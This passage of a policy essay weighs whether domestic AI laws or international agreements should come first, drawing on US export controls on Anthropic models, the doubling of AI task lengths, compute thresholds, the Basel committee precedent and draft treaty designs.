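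In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. The government's best reply is that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a copy. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading of the law.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. The government therefore used a temporary order to get commitments that went beyond the two models.

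The US government could use the same power to apply parts of an international agreement. If governments agreed that developers must let an approved laboratory test each new model before release, the Commerce Department could require an export licence and refuse it until the model had been tested. If the courts accepted this, the department could probably act within days. But a company that could check its customers' nationality could still sell the model to Americans without a licence, and the power would do little to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the United States.

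Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set standards and a procedure for blocking dangerous models. The June directive shows that officials can move quickly without either, at least when a company cooperates. The lack of a standard would be a serious fault in an international rule, because other governments could not tell in advance when Washington would act or whether it was treating American and foreign developers alike.

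### What 69 months could mean for AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature 69 months before the United States enacted a law to implement it. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double about 17 times in 69 months, a roughly 130,000-fold increase. AI that could initially complete tasks that take a person an hour would then be able to complete tasks that take about 65 years of full-time work.

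This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the trend will last nearly six years. It is also hard to imagine how anyone would test a model on a 65-year task, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were eight months, task length would grow about 400-fold instead of 130,000-fold.

The American delay was also unusually long, partly because a dispute over Iran held up the bill. Japan passed its law about 27 months after the Convention opened for signature. A delay of that length would allow fewer than seven doublings, or about hundredfold growth.

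The calculation is still useful because the chemicals barely changed while Congress deliberated. Sarin was no more dangerous in 1998 than in 1993, so the rule still fitted when the law passed. An AI rule might no longer fit after a similar delay, even if AI progress is assumed to be much slower.

A compute threshold would also become outdated. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for 69 months, the largest training runs would grow about 2,900-fold, and a threshold that covered only the largest run at the start might cover many ordinary models by the end. Better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so the threshold could also miss some models it was meant to cover.

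### Revising the rule by committee

Supporters of making international rules first can reply that states need not negotiate a new treaty each time AI changes. They could agree on the institutions and main duties once, and let a committee revise the technical details. The Basel Committee has revised its capital rules this way.

Committees can also be slow. The Basel Committee took about six years to agree on Basel II, roughly as long as the United States took to pass a law implementing the chemical weapons treaty. The United States adopted its own Basel II rule more than three years after the committee's agreement.

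A narrow technical change can be much faster. The 2019 change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list took effect internationally in about seven months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double less than twice in that time. But many members were slow to update their own laws, so a national AI law would do better to refer to the international threshold than to copy its current figure.

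Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to review the threshold in their proposed treaty. The researchers Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise a compute threshold every couple of months. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its threshold, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require a new cabinet secretary to adjust its threshold every year.

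This answers much of the objection about time, as long as the danger still depends on what the rule measures. A committee can lower a training compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But if most of the danger comes from how people run models, officials may need to monitor inference, and their existing powers may not cover that.

### Designs that do not wait for the whole law

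Some proposals try to avoid the choice between regulating at home first and negotiating first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional" treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold. The audits would examine the model and the company's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

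This design gives states more time, because they could agree on oversight before agreeing on exactly which models to stop. It also addresses some of the gaps in a compute threshold, since auditors could consider factors other than compute. But two institutes could still reach different conclusions from the same immature tests. The design also leaves most of the problem of authority unsolved, because governments would have to give the institutes power to order a pause. Britain's institute, for example, tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access.

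The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes further, but the institute also describes a staged plan for building up to the full agreement. Under the full agreement, the executive council would begin with only the United States and China, which could add other powerful states. The council's small size should make it easier to revise the rules as AI changes.

The draft's inspections would make its compute limits easier to check before secure chips are ready. They would help less with its restrictions on AI research, because a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Inspectors would have to enforce those restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to that research, which is few enough to make monitoring conceivable.

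The draft leaves authority almost entirely to national governments. It would ban large training runs and some research, and neither the EU AI Act nor Trump's June order gives officials such broad powers. Starting in stages would give legislatures time to act, though perhaps not much. The drafters estimate that if the United States and China stopped, developers in another country might catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covered them too. They also think the agreement will be less effective the more AI advances before it begins.

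Caputo and colleagues start with domestic law, advising the British government to write its frontier AI bill so that British regulators could rely on credible assurances from regulators abroad. Britain would keep the power to intervene directly in an emergency, including against foreign companies whose models could cause substantial and foreseeable harm in Britain.

For example, a law could let a British regulator accept an American institute's test of a model instead of repeating it. If several countries later agreed on a common test, the regulator could accept that under the same law. This would greatly ease the problems of authority and time, because Parliament would not have to legislate again after the agreement. The law would not settle what the test should measure or whether a foreign regulator had carried it out honestly.

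A country that passed such a law would in one sense be acting first, but the law would not need to match the later agreement. Parliament could create the regulator and leave much of the rule for governments to settle together. This would answer the objection that a state cannot make promises it has no regulator to carry out, and it would not commit Britain to standards that other countries might reject.

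The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, calls for international agreements to stop other countries from developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also create a department with the power to approve models and enforce safety rules, which is much of the authority a strict agreement would need. But the bill would pause American development before any other country had agreed to stop, so it would meet strong objections about competition with China.

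A narrower law might let officials adopt internationally agreed tests and reporting rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.
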